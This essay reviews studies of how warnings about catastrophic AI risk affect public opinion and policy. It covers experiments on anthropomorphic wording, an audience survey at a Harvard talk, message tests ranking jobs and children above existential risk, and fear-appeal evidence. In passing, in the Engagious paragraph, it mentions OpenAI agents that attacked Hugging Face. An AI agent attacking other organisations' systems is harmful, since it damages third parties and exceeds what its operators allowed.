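Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't, though this measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the shift. The readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, so campaigners who want more testing may weaken faith in their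 own remedy when they warn of catastrophe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers' views about humans losing control of AI had changed.

The main part of the experiment tested the effect of wording on another 718 people. They read neutral articles, some of which described AI in human terms, with phrases such as "how they think", and some of which didn't. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. An article's content seemed to matter more than whether it made AI sound like a person.

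The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had modest effects. Reading about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in a study of 3,000 people, and by 0.25 in a later study of 4,800. A study of 3,000 people between those two found weak evidence that the same headlines made immediate harms seem less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

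A live event can also change people's estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, which was followed by a discussion in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity if companies went largely unchecked rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

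The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing that AI might kill everyone. Even before the talk, their typical estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although that survey did not ask researchers to assume that companies would go unchecked. The study had no comparison group, the speaker was one of its authors, and some people may have wanted to please him. The result shows that a sympathetic audience can become more worried in an hour, but not whether anyone stayed worried.

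Other researchers have asked which subjects move people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*) tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many people any of them would move to act. The researchers also work for campaigning groups that want to mobilise the public.

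They attribute the result partly to a theory that reminders of death make people defensive. That explanation is doubtful because Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found no support for any of them. A simpler explanation is that people find it easier to imagine losing a job.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests a way to combine the subjects. In July and August, the consultancy asked groups of conservative and liberal men and women to record their reactions to messages as they heard them. The story that worked with every group began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and only then to catastrophe. These were small discussion groups, so the finding is suggestive at best, but it is plausible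 that a real incident makes a future one easier to believe.

A campaign that starts with jobs may win laws about jobs, just as one about children may win rules for companion chatbots. Those may be good laws, but they would do little to stop a company from losing control of a superintelligence. Message tests don't measure this drawback. Campaigners whose real fear is extinction also risk their credibility if they talk mainly about something else and people find out.

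### From opinion to policy

Nearly all of these studies measure only what people say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles on frightening messages about vaccines. The messages generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. This is only one study, but a treaty is far harder to get than a vaccination, so frightening warnings may not produce one either.

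Public support for restricting AI already goes well beyond current policy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a 2023 poll in which about 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause, but no pause followed. The support may have been shallow. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, hardly anyone searched the web for "AI regulation" after the 2023 letters or the Bletchley summit. Searches rose only in August 2025, with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

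A warning is more likely to change policy if it requests a particular decision from a particular person. The 2023 extinction statement did not request a decision from anyone. SB 1047 forced California's governor to decide, and even his veto led to a milder law a year later.
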